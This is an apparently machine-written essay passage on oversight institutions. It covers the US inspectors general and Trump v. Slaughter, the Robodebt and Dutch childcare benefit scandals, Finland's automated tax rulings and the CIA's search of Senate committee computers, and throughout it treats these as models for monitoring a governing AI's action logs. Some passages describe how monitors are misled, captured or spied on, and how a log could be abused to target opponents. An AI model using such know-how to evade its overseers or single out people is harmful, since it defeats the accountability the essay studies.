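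The judge may well have been right about the law of injunctions. But she treated the 30 days' notice as the inspector's right, when it is mainly useful to Congress. With notice, a committee could ask what the inspector was working on and whether the president's reasons were true. The inspector could finish a report, or at least warn people about it. Someone who monitors an AI system's logs could likewise use the notice period to give Congress what she had found, which she couldn't do if she were locked out the day she was dismissed. The decision lets a president skip the notice at the cost, perhaps, of some back pay.

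Even the back pay is uncertain. Reyes put the rest of the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, about the president's power to remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which it did in June 2026. On 20 July she told both sides to prepare for motions for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) and to schedule a conference in late August. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Storch v. Hegseth* listed no relief for the inspectors as of July, 18 months after they lost their posts.

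### The offices under new management

An inspector general's office stays open after its head is removed, and it keeps its auditors and its right to the records. The dismissals changed who decided what to look at and what to publish.

At the VA, Trump chose Cheryl Mason, a former senior adviser to the department's secretary, Doug Collins. NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, published in August 2026, describes her first year using staff interviews and draft reports. In at least one case she cut whole sections of a report on how the loss of primary care doctors had affected the health system. She abolished the inspector general's public preliminary alerts after Collins' office complained that they were distracting senior staff. Such alerts are well suited to early warnings about AI systems already in use, such as the one about chat tools. She also ended the custom of offering Congress a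 briefing before a report came out.

Mason confirmed several of the facts but disputes the interpretation. She told NOTUS that the alerts were burdensome and had little impact, and that she passes on Collins' concerns but makes the final decision herself. Employees say she told them the deleted material was outside the report's scope. Her explanations could all be true. An inspector is entitled to edit reports, and some of her predecessors' alerts may have been a waste of time. But readers outside the office cannot tell an ordinary editorial decision from a favour to the secretary, and Congress made the office independent so that they would not have to guess.

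The pattern extends beyond the VA. The Labor Department's inspector general, Anthony D'Esposito, is a former Republican congressman. Two people told NOTUS that soon after taking office he fired the career official in charge of investigations, who was leading an inquiry into the secretary. At the Education Department, the acting inspector general, René Rocque, complained to Congress in 2025 that the department was stonewalling a review of its staff cuts, and Trump soon replaced her. The acting head of the inspector general's office at Housing and Urban Development told staff that Congress had meant inspectors to be "the strong right arm of the secretary".

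A president can also use a friendly inspector general against his opponents. *Trump Fired the Watchdogs. Their Replacements Have a Different Mission* (2026), an article reposted on a Democratic congressman's website, reports that one inspector appointed by Trump singled out New York's attorney general, Letitia James, while the administration was withholding money from her state. Public attacks don't prove that anybody has slanted an audit, but an inspector who wants to help the president could abuse the right to see all records. The tax AI's log, which let the auditor discover unequal enforcement, could also let such an inspector find discrepancies in opposition donors' returns and single those donors out for enforcement.

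In the autumn of 2025 OMB also withheld funding from the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, which trains inspectors' staff, investigates complaints against inspectors and runs the website that publishes their reports. The website went offline. OMB released part of the money after senators, including Republicans, objected. NOTUS reports that a bill in the House would abolish the council and give some of its duties to OMB. Secure tenure for the leaders of a monitoring body is of limited use if the government can withhold the money needed to publish the body's reports.

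The best figures on output come from the Partnership for Public Service, whose analysis NOTUS also used. In the first half of fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to March 2026), the average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department issued 15 per cent fewer audit reports and 25 per cent fewer investigative reports than in the same period of 2020 to 2024. By May 2026 these offices had on average 19 per cent fewer staff than in December 2024. The Treasury, Education and Housing offices had lost the largest shares of their staff, between 25 and 31 per cent each, and their investigative reports fell the most, each by more than half.

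The federal government shut down for 43 days in October and November 2025, nearly a quarter of the half-year in question. Not every office stops work in a shutdown, but the lost weeks could account for a good part of the 15 per cent fall. They would explain less of the difference between departments, which is what links the fall to staff cuts. Counts of reports also don't measure quality, so an office that published as many audits as before but left out whatever might upset the secretary would show no decline.

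Capture also did not stop all useful work. The Homeland Security inspector general kept complaining about blocked access to databases, and several new inspectors general are eager to find fraud, which is a large part of the job. If a contractor's AI were overcharging the government, an inspector general loyal to the president would have good reason to expose it. The same inspector general might not expose an AI that was following the president's own instructions.

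### *Trump v. Slaughter* and the case for presidential control

The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026, makes it much harder for Congress to protect inspectors general from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court struck down, by six votes to three, the law that allowed the president to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The Court also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had protected the heads of independent commissions for 90 years.

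Chief Justice Roberts' argument starts from the Constitution's grant of "the executive power" to one president. If all executive power belongs to the president, anyone who uses some of it does so on his behalf and must answer to him. The Court treated the power to remove them as part of executive power, and found support in the debates of the first Congress in 1789 and in later practice. The FTC issues binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, all of which the Court counts as executive.

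On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protection of Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition".

Justice Sotomayor, joined in dissent by Justices Kagan and Jackson, pointed out that the Constitution doesn't mention removal, apart from impeachment, and argued that people disagreed about it from the beginning. She asked why only the agency in charge of monetary policy should be exempt from the rule. She also asked what would happen to lesser officers and civil servants who exercise some executive power, and predicted "chaos" in the lower courts.

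Eric Soskin, one of the dismissed inspectors, supported presidential control and took the government's side in *Storch*. During his first term, Trump had appointed him to the Department of Transportation. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (Soskin, 2025), he argues that an inspector wields public power and that the public can hold him to account only through the president it elected. An inspector whom nobody can remove might pursue his own politics, and voters could do nothing about it. The State of Florida (2025) and 19 other states also supported the government.

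Soskin also makes a practical argument that calling inspectors general mere employees to protect their jobs would weaken them, because their rank as senior officers of the United States lets them stand up to a Cabinet secretary. He says their independence always rested on presidents' respect for a tradition rather than on law. The dismissals of January 2025 seem to support that view, though they might also persuade someone who wants reliable monitors to stop relying on tradition.

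Some evidence supports the worry about unaccountable monitors. *Who's Watching the Watchdogs?* (Lucas 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, found the inspectors' council missing deadlines and discarding complaints against inspectors that it should have investigated. A body that reads a log of the state's dealings with every citizen would also need close oversight.

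But if the president can dismiss a monitor at will, he can dismiss a good one as easily as a bad one. The 2022 rule addressed this by letting the president remove a biased or lazy inspector but requiring him to tell Congress why. That would be easy for a president with a good reason and much harder for one who wanted to stop an inquiry. It is unclear whether even this rule will survive. It requires the president to give notice, but not to have cause, and the court didn't consider it in *Slaughter*. *Storch* may settle the question.

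### Whether reading a log is "executive power"

The Court declined to define the limits of executive power, but said, as an example, that an agency exercises that power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. A body that received action logs, searched them and published what it found would not act against any private party, since it would not make rules, decide claims or sue anyone.

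*Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) supports this distinction. The Supreme Court took away most of the first Federal Election Commission's enforcement powers because members of Congress had appointed some of its commissioners. But it let the commission keep its essentially investigative and informative powers, since Congress could have given the same work to one of its own committees. If a congressional committee may read a log and report on it, those powers can't belong to the president alone.

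A serious reply draws on an earlier Supreme Court decision, quoted in Soskin's brief, which says that the most plainly executive power is "appointing, overseeing, and controlling those who execute the laws". An official inside the executive branch who oversees a department's AI is arguably exercising part of that power. On that view, what matters is whom the monitor reads the log for, and an inspector general, unlike a committee reading it for Congress, reads it at least partly for the president.

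In any case, today's inspectors general would be hard to describe as officials who only read records. Their agents make arrests, they subpoena companies, and the inspector general for health has the clearly executive power to bar a doctor from billing Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board more closely resembles a body that only reads logs. Its five members, no more than three from one party, review counterterrorism programmes, including surveillance, for their effect on privacy. They can see secret records, but they can only advise and report. In January 2025 the White House dismissed three members whom Democrats had chosen, leaving one, too few for the board to conduct most of its business. Two of the three sued, and in May 2025 a district judge found the dismissals unlawful. The statute doesn't say that the president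 needs cause to remove a member, but the judge inferred from the board's purpose and design that members had some protection. An appeals court put his ruling on hold that summer.

A year later *Slaughter* removed much of the legal basis for that ruling. Until then the Court had recognised an exception, drawn from *Humphrey's Executor*, for expert commissions that don't wield substantial executive power, a description that seems to fit the board. The majority overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. One could still argue that a board with no executive power at all needs no exception, but it would be risky for Congress to build a monitoring system for AI on this argument before a court had accepted it.

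The argument for protecting such a body's members from dismissal weakens as the body gains power. A body that reads logs would be much more effective if it could also subpoena the cloud company that runs the model, fine a developer who deleted records, or switch off an AI that ignored a court. But each of these powers would make it look more like the FTC, and so make its members easier to dismiss. American law now comes close to forcing a choice between strong powers and protection from dismissal for a monitor inside the executive branch. The inspectors general had a middle position and ended up with little power and little protection.

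Inspectors general may have less protection from dismissal than their staff. The Supreme Court left open how far a president can directly remove lower-ranking officers appointed by a department head, and it said little about ordinary civil servants. In October 2026 a federal judge in New York, Jesse Furman, ruled that the Justice Department had unlawfully dismissed Maurene Comey, a career prosecutor. The government had argued that the Constitution allowed it to ignore her civil service protections. Furman thought accepting this argument would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner, *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*, 2026). The department plans to appeal (IBTimes UK, *Trump Administration Illegally Fired Prosecutor in Epstein-Maxwell Cases, Judge Rules*, 2026).

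If the ruling stands, an auditor who reads an AI's log would have some protection against dismissal even when her boss has none, but she might still be reassigned. A senior investigator at the Education Department's inspector general's office stayed employed but had to move to a post in technology services, and lost her law enforcement status as a result. An employee told NOTUS that the move had left all the agents worried about drawing attention to themselves.

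Congress could require every department that uses a governing AI to have a second custodian for its log outside the executive branch, like the one Albania could add for its tenders. This safeguard wouldn't depend on anyone's tenure. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned the general procedural rules that Congress sets for how agencies do their work. The president could veto the bill. If it became law, he could still dismiss the inspector general, but her successor could check the department's log against the second custodian's record.

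## Ombudsmen: Australia's Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Unlike an American inspector general, who works inside a department, an ombudsman works outside it and starts from complaints by the people it deals with. Anyone who thinks a public office has treated them badly can complain, free of charge and without a lawyer. The ombudsman asks the office for its account, reads the file and judges whether it acted lawfully and fairly. Sweden's parliament created the first such post in 1809, and most democracies now have one.

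Complaints are a form of "fire alarm" oversight, but most ombudsmen can also open an inquiry without a complaint, which Australians call an own-motion investigation. An ombudsman could use this power to search a governing AI's action log for patterns that no complainant could see. After an inquiry, however, an ombudsman can usually only recommend an apology, a payment or a new procedure. If the agency refuses, the ombudsman can tell parliament and the newspapers.

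In 2017 the Australian and Dutch ombudsmen each reported on harsh treatment of people who relied on benefits, but the harm continued for years in both countries. It could continue without anyone dismissing either ombudsman, because Australian officials misled theirs and the Dutch ombudsman recognised the wrong but could not compel a remedy.

### How Robodebt created debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) began in 2015 to recover welfare overpayments. People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held a single figure from each employer, often for a whole year. DHS's software compared the two. If a recipient did not explain a difference, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights it covered and treated the result as their actual earnings.

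Suppose, with invented figures and simplified rules, that a casual shop assistant earns $26,000 in a year. She earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when the shop has no shifts for her. In those fortnights she claims a benefit of $500, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. She correctly receives the full amount, $6,500 in total. The software divides $26,000 by 26 and gets $1,000 a fortnight. On that income her benefit would have been only $50, so she seems to have been overpaid by $450 in each of the 13 fortnights. DHS demands $5,850 from her, perhaps with a 10 per cent recovery fee, although she owes nothing.

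Averaging does not harm people with a steady wage, and it can favour those who claimed benefits while earning more than usual. But many people on benefits have irregular work. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, concluded in 2023 that averaging, as DHS used it, did not give accurate results or comply with social security law.

DHS had compared the same records since 2004, but its officers investigated only about 20,000 of the riskiest cases a year and could ask employers for payslips. Under the new scheme, recipients had to find the payslips themselves, for jobs going back as far as 2010. DHS expected to do about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), the Ombudsman's report on the scheme. The government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from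 381,000 people, according to The New Daily's *'Gross betrayal'* (2023). The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* uses a wider count of more than 500,000 victims. Two mothers told the Royal Commission about sons who had died by suicide after the government pursued them under the scheme.

The software followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, so it was much simpler than what people now call AI. But like a governing AI, it prepared government decisions and, when a recipient did not reply, effectively made them.

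### What the departments told the Ombudsman

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's office received 241 complaints about the new debts between November 2016 and January 2017. On 10 January it opened an own-motion investigation and asked DHS for documents, including legal advice, according to the office's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023).

In 2014, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for the benefit laws, received advice that averaging might not be consistent with those laws. DSS left this advice out of its reply to a request of 19 February 2017. The Royal Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had decided to withhold it, according to Government News' *DSS public servants involved in deception of ombudsman*.

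The investigators later received the 2014 advice, along with new advice from 2017 that the Royal Commission considered wrong and the result of pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. DSS told them that DHS had revised its plan in 2015, that the revised plan needed no change in the law, and that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. All three claims were false. DSS withheld the instructions to the 2014 lawyer, which would have shown that the proposal was the same. The Royal Commission set this out in a sealed chapter, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) quotes.

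The anti-corruption commission found in March 2026 that Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It did not refer her for prosecution, because her key admissions could not be used in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak. The Royal Commission had also found against a second DSS official over the Ombudsman's investigation, but the anti-corruption commission concluded that her conduct was not corrupt.

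Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman in 2017, had reasons to be suspicious even without the missing papers. His staff doubted the departments' legal position, but he told the Royal Commission that they "couldn't land a crisp, contrary view", so he chose not to comment on legality and did not refer the question to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023). He also said the department's staff had been "highly invested" in defending the programme. The Royal Commission counted at least seven reasons to doubt the scheme was lawful and thought the problem should have been obvious to him, according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*.

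Glenn's report, published in April 2017, dealt mostly with unclear letters, a missing telephone number and poor staff training. It made eight recommendations on these matters, and DHS accepted them all. It also called the debts "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". DHS had only the shop assistant's annual pay, so by this test her false debt of $5,850 would have been accurate. Although the report did say that averaging overstated some debts, readers who wanted reassurance could rely on its description of the debts as accurate.

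Officials told a later minister, Michael Keenan, that the scheme's legal basis was sound and that the Ombudsman had endorsed its ability to calculate debts, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the Royal Commission's findings. The Ombudsman's investigation had given ministers something to quote, and the Royal Commission judged that it had done more harm than good.

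### The section on legality

Glenn's successor, Michael Manthorpe, checked in 2019 whether DHS had carried out the eight recommendations. His draft report contained a section on whether the scheme was lawful. In February he sent the draft to DHS's secretary, Renée Leon, for comment, as ombudsmen routinely do to catch mistakes and let the agency respond.

Leon asked Manthorpe to take the section out. A recipient, Madeleine Masterton, had just challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and Leon argued that the Ombudsman's comments might influence the judges. She also wrote that the legal position was "not uncertain". Manthorpe agreed on 13 March. Two weeks later government lawyers advised DHS that Masterton had good prospects of winning, but Leon didn't tell him, although his report had not yet come out. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Royal Commission found that Leon's statements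 to him were misleading and that the real purpose of her request was to avoid public and political scrutiny.

When the report appeared in April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) announced "significant progress" on the recommendations. In September the Solicitor-General advised that averaging did not comply with the law, and in November the government stopped raising debts solely on that basis. Masterton's case and another like it had forced the government to address whether averaging was lawful. AUSPUBLAW's *Beyond ‘quiet criticism’* (2023) points out that a court cannot act until somebody sues, and that the Ombudsman, which could investigate on its own initiative, should have made up for this.

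A complete action log would have been of limited help to Glenn, who already knew that the software averaged people's income. It would have shown the same calculation in every debt that relied on averaging, roughly half to two-thirds of debts in the scheme's later years. Glenn needed to know whether the law allowed averaging, and the best evidence was in another department's legal files. A monitor checking the legal authority for an AI's decisions therefore needs the legal advice the AI's principal received, including any advice the principal chose to ignore.

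### New powers and the cancelled payments

The Royal Commission noted that officials faced no penalty for ignoring a request for documents from Glenn's office (quoted in Parliament of Australia, *Introduction and key issues*). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a legal duty on heads of departments and their staff to use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman, and stronger powers for the Ombudsman to obtain information. It also recommended that the Ombudsman keep a log of communications with any department under investigation. Such a log might have discouraged Leon from making her request, if she had known that somebody would read it later.

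Parliament passed the duty and the stronger powers, which took effect on 15 February 2025, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS*. The Lawyer Mag's *Federal government strengthens accountability measures after Robodebt inquiry* describes a new offence of failing to give the Ombudsman reasonable facilities. Fellows notes in *Bills Digest No. 22, 2024-25* that the changes go further in some respects than the Royal Commission asked.

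The anti-corruption commission thinks such reforms should prevent a repeat. They should certainly help against an official who is slow or forgetful, but they will help less against one who is prepared to lie, because the Ombudsman still has to notice that a document is missing. A right to search the department's files directly is more useful against a dishonest official than a duty on officials to answer questions. The Ombudsman still cannot order a department to switch anything off.

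The Ombudsman's next large investigation of automation, into the Targeted Compliance Framework, went better. Under the framework, job seekers can lose their benefits if they miss appointments or apply for too few jobs. A 2022 law required a human official to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling payments, but nobody changed the software to match. The software cancelled the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, according to AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled*. The welfare organisation ACOSS (2025) complained to the Ombudsman in December 2024.

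In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, said in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* that the cancellations were "not lawful" and that the employment department had not set up the digital safeguards that the 2022 law required. This time he had seen the unfavourable legal advice. InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* reports that the department received draft advice in March 2024 about the risk that it was breaking the law, and kept cancelling payments.

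It is hard to tell how much the new powers contributed, because they had been in force for only six months and the Royal Commission's criticism had given the office a strong reason not to avoid the question of legality again. The finding came more than a year after the last of the 964 cancellations.

Anderson followed it with the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), which examined how the agencies were correcting the cancellations and who was checking the private employment firms that make decisions about job seekers. The employment department (DEWR) accepted the recommendations that applied to it, and said in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* that during 2026 it would remove automated decisions wherever the law required. That is a better response than in 2017, but it still depends on the department carrying it out.

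### The Dutch tax authority and the 232 families

The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, also pays childcare benefit. In 2014 it suspected fraud at Dadim, a childminding agency, and stopped the benefit of parents who used the agency. *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play"), a report by the National Ombudsman's investigators van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder (2017), described the treatment of 232 of these families as disproportionately harsh. The Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, recommended that the tax authority apologise and compensate the parents.

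Within a month, officials had written the responsible minister a memo on the legal consequences of apologising (Belastingdienst, *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang de juridische gevolgen van excuses aan burgers*, 2017). Van Zutphen received a formal reply in November, but the following April he was still writing to ask about the apologies and how many parents had lodged objections (see the reply, Belastingdienst, 2018). In 2018 the Belastingdienst conceded that it should have established whether the parents were entitled to the benefit before stopping it.

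By then some families had been in trouble for four years, and the tax authority was still fighting them in court. It wanted one family to repay its 2014 benefit because the family had not paid all its childcare costs that year. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, held that the family had been unable to pay its costs for September to December because the tax authority had suddenly stopped the benefit. According to the tax publisher Nextens, van Zutphen used the ruling to ask the minister again for a solution for all the families.

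In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, one member counted six sets of parliamentary questions, a report by the Ombudsman and another by the Children's Ombudsman before the tax authority apologised. The wider scandal involved tens of thousands of parents, some of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros each. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called it an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the next month. Klaas Dijkhoff of the governing VVD party opened the later debate in the Tweede Kamer by saying that the inquiry had not found a handful of villains carrying out a malicious plan.

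Van Zutphen's office had correctly described the injustice in 2017, based on the cases of one agency's customers. Better access to documents might have led it to the other victims sooner, but it would not have made the tax authority pay. Compensation would have cost money, and an apology might have helped parents sue. Such reasons for doing nothing can outweigh an ombudsman's recommendation, and in this case they did for years.

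### Automated tax decisions in Finland

A few Finnish taxpayers complained at about the same time that the tax administration's software had made mistakes. One had failed to resolve a discrepancy because the software kept sending different enquiries about it. The software then billed the taxpayer for tax already paid, plus a 20 per cent surcharge, and an official cancelled the bill only on appeal.

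Unlike Glenn, Maija Sakslin, a deputy to Finland's Parliamentary Ombudsman, did not treat these complaints as a customer service problem. She asked what law allowed software to decide people's taxes with no official involved. According to Hirvonen (2022), she found no appropriate and precise law that did, and she questioned which official would answer for a wrong decision. In November 2019 she concluded that the procedure did not meet the constitution's requirements.

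She had asked the government to examine without delay what rules the whole public administration needed, as her office, the Eduskunnan oikeusasiamiehen kanslia, later recalled in *Lausuntopyyntö luonnoksesta hallituksen esitykseksi eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (2022). Parliament passed general rules on automated decisions in 2023. The Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making* explains how one agency applies them. People learn that software decided their case, and they can ask for a review if the decision went against them. The agency must also record, for each kind of automated decision, why it uses automation and which laws apply.

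Sakslin secured a legal basis for the automation and a notice for citizens. These changes took more than three years but covered every agency. She did not stop the automation, and YTJ's *Automated decision-making* confirms that the tax administration still makes some decisions entirely by software.

Part of the difference was that she asked whether a statute existed. The tax administration could not hide the answer, because anybody can look it up, whereas Glenn's investigation depended on advice in a department's files. She also had allies. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee raised similar problems from 2016 to 2019, as Ahonen describes, and told ministries to stop proposing separate automation rules for each field until the government had looked at the whole subject. A ministry that wanted to automate more therefore had a reason to support a general law. The Finnish constitution requires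 the ombudsman to report shortcomings in legislation to parliament each year, according to the Parliamentary Ombudsman of Finland's *Summary of the Annual Report 2019*. It also allows the ombudsman to prosecute officials, which makes a letter from that office harder to ignore.

Sakslin's task was easier in one respect, because the government could satisfy her by passing a law it needed anyway, without compensating thousands of families. Her success is therefore only weak evidence that a Finnish ombudsman would have done better with the Dutch scandal.

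### What complaints can reveal

Glenn reported that many of those who wrote to the Commonwealth Ombudsman did not know that DHS had averaged their income. Because people complain about what they can see, they wrote about debts they couldn't explain and telephone calls that nobody answered. Glenn said he had based the focus of his investigation on the complaints, which helps explain why so much of his report is about letters and telephone lines.

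Robodebt was still fairly well suited to complaints, because everybody it harmed received a demand for money. Dutch parents also knew when their benefit had stopped, but they did not know that the tax authority used a self-learning model to select applications for checking, or that for some years an applicant's score depended partly on Dutch citizenship. The 232 families in van Zutphen's report had an agency in common, which made it easier to see that their cases were connected. Parents with high scores had no such link. Only somebody with a right to examine the model, such as the Dutch audit office, could have discovered what they shared.

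Complaints may also be too rare to reveal political bias. DHS sent debt notices under the new system to 126,571 people in 2016, and the Ombudsman's 241 complaints amount to roughly one for every 500 people. (The periods do not match exactly, and the count leaves out complaints from the first two months of the full rollout.) If an AI wrongly stopped the benefits of 1,000 people in a district that votes for the opposition and 500 in an equally large district that votes for the government, the ombudsman would get two complaints from the first district and one from the second at the Robodebt rate. If people in the opposition district trusted the state less and complained half as often, the ombudsman would get one from each, and the AI would look impartial.

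Notices like the Finnish ones would help people complain about the right thing. People who know that software made a decision can ask for the reasons and for a human to review it. But they cannot learn from the notice that the software would have treated a neighbour better, and people whom an AI has only ranked lower on a list may never get a notice.

Complaints are more useful for deciding where to look. Three complaints about stopped benefits would not show whether politics played a part, but they would justify the ombudsman in requesting, on its own initiative, every stopped benefit in the action log, with the rule and the district for each. The ombudsman would need a legal right to the whole log and staff who could analyse the data, because most ombudsmen have spent their careers reading one file at a time.

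## Legislative committees: the US Senate's inquiry into CIA detention

If a ministry ignores an ombudsman's advice, the ombudsman can complain to parliament, which can cut off the ministry's money, change the law and, in many countries, bring down the government. Legislatures leave the detailed work of watching ministries to committees. The US Senate's intelligence committee spent more than five years reading the CIA's records of how it had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects. The committee's staff had to find patterns in millions of secret records that the agency itself kept, and a committee reading a governing AI's action log would face much the same task.

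### What a committee can use

A committee of the US Congress can demand documents and testimony with a subpoena. If an official refuses, Congress can hold the official in contempt, but it then normally needs the Justice Department to prosecute or a court to order compliance. The Justice Department answers to the president and is unlikely to prosecute somebody for obeying the president, and a lawsuit can take years, so a subpoena is often most useful as a threat.

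Congress also decides what each department may spend, and it can forbid spending on a particular AI system. The president can veto a spending bill, but that would also block the department's other funding. Forbidding spending may be the surest way for a legislature to switch an AI off, though it takes a majority in both chambers and a lot of time.

At hearings, members question officials in public and under oath. Hearings are good for getting a commitment or an admission but poor for examining data, because each member usually has only a few minutes. The committee's own staff read the records. One advantage they have over an inspector general's staff is that the president cannot replace their boss.

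Finally, a committee can publish its findings. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress from prosecution and lawsuits over their legislative work. The Senate's rules also allow the intelligence committee to ask the full Senate to vote on publishing secret material that the president wants to withhold.

### Six million pages on the CIA's computers

The CIA began its detention programme in 2002. In a Senate speech, *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report*, the intelligence committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein (2014), said that most of the committee's members first heard of the programme in September 2006, hours before President Bush told the public. In December 2007 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of early interrogations. The CIA's director assured the committee that written cables described the same sessions, and offered to let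 it read them. Two committee staff members spent nights and weekends over many months reading the cables, and found treatment far harsher than the agency had described. On 5 March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full inquiry.

The committee wanted the CIA to send the documents to its offices, as in earlier inquiries. It also wanted them uncensored, with the true names of officers and the locations of the secret prisons, and told the CIA it would issue a subpoena, according to the CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2014). Leon Panetta, the new CIA director, offered a compromise that let the committee's staff read uncensored documents, but only on CIA-run computers in a CIA building in northern Virginia.

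The CIA then hired contractors to read each of 6.2 million pages several times before releasing it. They looked for unrelated material and for anything the president might withhold under executive privilege, which presidents claim in order to keep some advice and deliberations secret. The committee's staff received the pages without an index, so they asked for a search tool.

In letters in June 2009, the committee asked for its own network drive. The only CIA staff who could enter it would be technicians, and they could not share its contents. Panetta replied that other CIA staff would also need access to the network, to load documents and review what left the building. The accountability board later found no signed agreement. It also found that the committee's drive was only a partition of a shared network. CIA administrators could see all of it. Security software recorded nearly everything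 the Senate staff did there, and a banner at each login warned them to expect no privacy.

In May 2010 the staff noticed that they could no longer open some documents. CIA employees first denied removing them, then blamed contractors, and then said the White House had ordered it, which the White House denied. Feinstein said the CIA removed roughly 870 documents or pages in February 2010 and another 50 in May. The board counted 926 documents and said the CIA removed them in May because it had released them by mistake before screening them for privilege. After the White House reviewed them, the CIA returned most and withheld the rest. It apologised and promised not to remove any more without permission.

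### The Panetta review and the search of staff files

Later that year the staff found drafts of the Panetta review, in which CIA employees had summarised for Panetta the documents going to the committee. According to Feinstein, the drafts acknowledged significant wrongdoing by the agency. They became much more important in June 2013, when the CIA's official reply to the committee's study disputed findings that its own employees had accepted.

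How the drafts reached the committee remains in dispute. Feinstein said the staff had used the CIA's search tool to find them among documents the CIA had supplied, and that she didn't know whether someone had put them there on purpose. The CIA considered them privileged and outside the scope of the inquiry. The board said a fault in the search tool, which wasn't fixed until April 2013, had let the staff reach protected files.

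Most of the drafts then disappeared from the committee's side of the network. The staff had printed copies, and they took part of one to a safe in the Senate. The 2009 arrangement required CIA reviewers to check documents before they left the building. Feinstein conceded that the staff had redacted the document themselves, removing names and locations as the CIA would have done. This was the weakest part of her case, although the staff probably could not have asked the CIA for permission without losing the document.

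When Feinstein asked for the complete review in late 2013, CIA lawyers suspected that her staff already had some of it. Between 9 and 12 January 2014, technicians acting on the lawyers' instructions used their administrator rights to search the drive of the committee's Democratic staff. The lawyers also had the agency's monitoring team find out who had opened or printed the drafts. The director, John Brennan, ordered a halt on 14 January and told Feinstein about the search the next day. Security officers nevertheless then ran a keyword search of all the Democratic staff's emails on the network. According to the board, they read five emails, none of which it considered important.

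Feinstein sent Brennan 12 questions about the search, and in March the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2014) had to send him similar questions in a formal letter. Meanwhile, Brennan publicly denied that the CIA had hacked the committee's computers, as ABA Journal's *Feinstein* reported.

### Rival referrals and no charges

The CIA's inspector general, David Buckley, reported the search to the Justice Department as a possible crime. On 7 February the agency's acting general counsel reported the Senate staff to the department, alleging that they had exploited the fault in the search tool. He had been the chief lawyer of the unit that ran the detention programme, and Feinstein said his name appeared more than 1,600 times in the committee's study. She saw his report as a possible attempt to intimidate her staff.

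In July, Buckley found that two CIA lawyers and three CIA technicians had improperly entered the committee's drive, and that the accusation against the Senate staff had no factual basis (CIA Office of Inspector General, *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet*, 2014). The Justice Department prosecuted neither side. A Senate aide told PBS that this was partly because the computers were on a CIA network, which the agency was entitled to monitor.

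Brennan asked an accountability board whether to discipline the employees. The board, which included former senator Evan Bayh and former White House counsel Robert Bauer, recommended no punishment. It thought that no clear rule had barred the employees from looking for CIA documents on the committee's drive, because there was no signed agreement, and that the Senate staff had consented to monitoring whenever they clicked past the login banner. It found that the lawyers had tried to keep the search narrow and that poor communication had led to the reading of emails. It also criticised Buckley's investigators for keeping incomplete records of their interviews.

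Buckley had seen the 2009 letters as a common understanding, which the employees broke, while the board saw them as an unfinished negotiation. Both readings are defensible, but because nobody had settled the rules, the CIA's ordinary security practice applied, under which the Senate staff were like any other users of a CIA computer.

### The fate of the report

The committee finished its study and, on 9 December 2014, published a summary of about 500 pages, which described the detention of at least 119 people. The full study runs to 6,700 pages with 38,000 footnotes (Feinstein, 2014, *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation*). It stayed secret, but the committee sent copies to the White House, the CIA and other agencies so that officials could learn from it.

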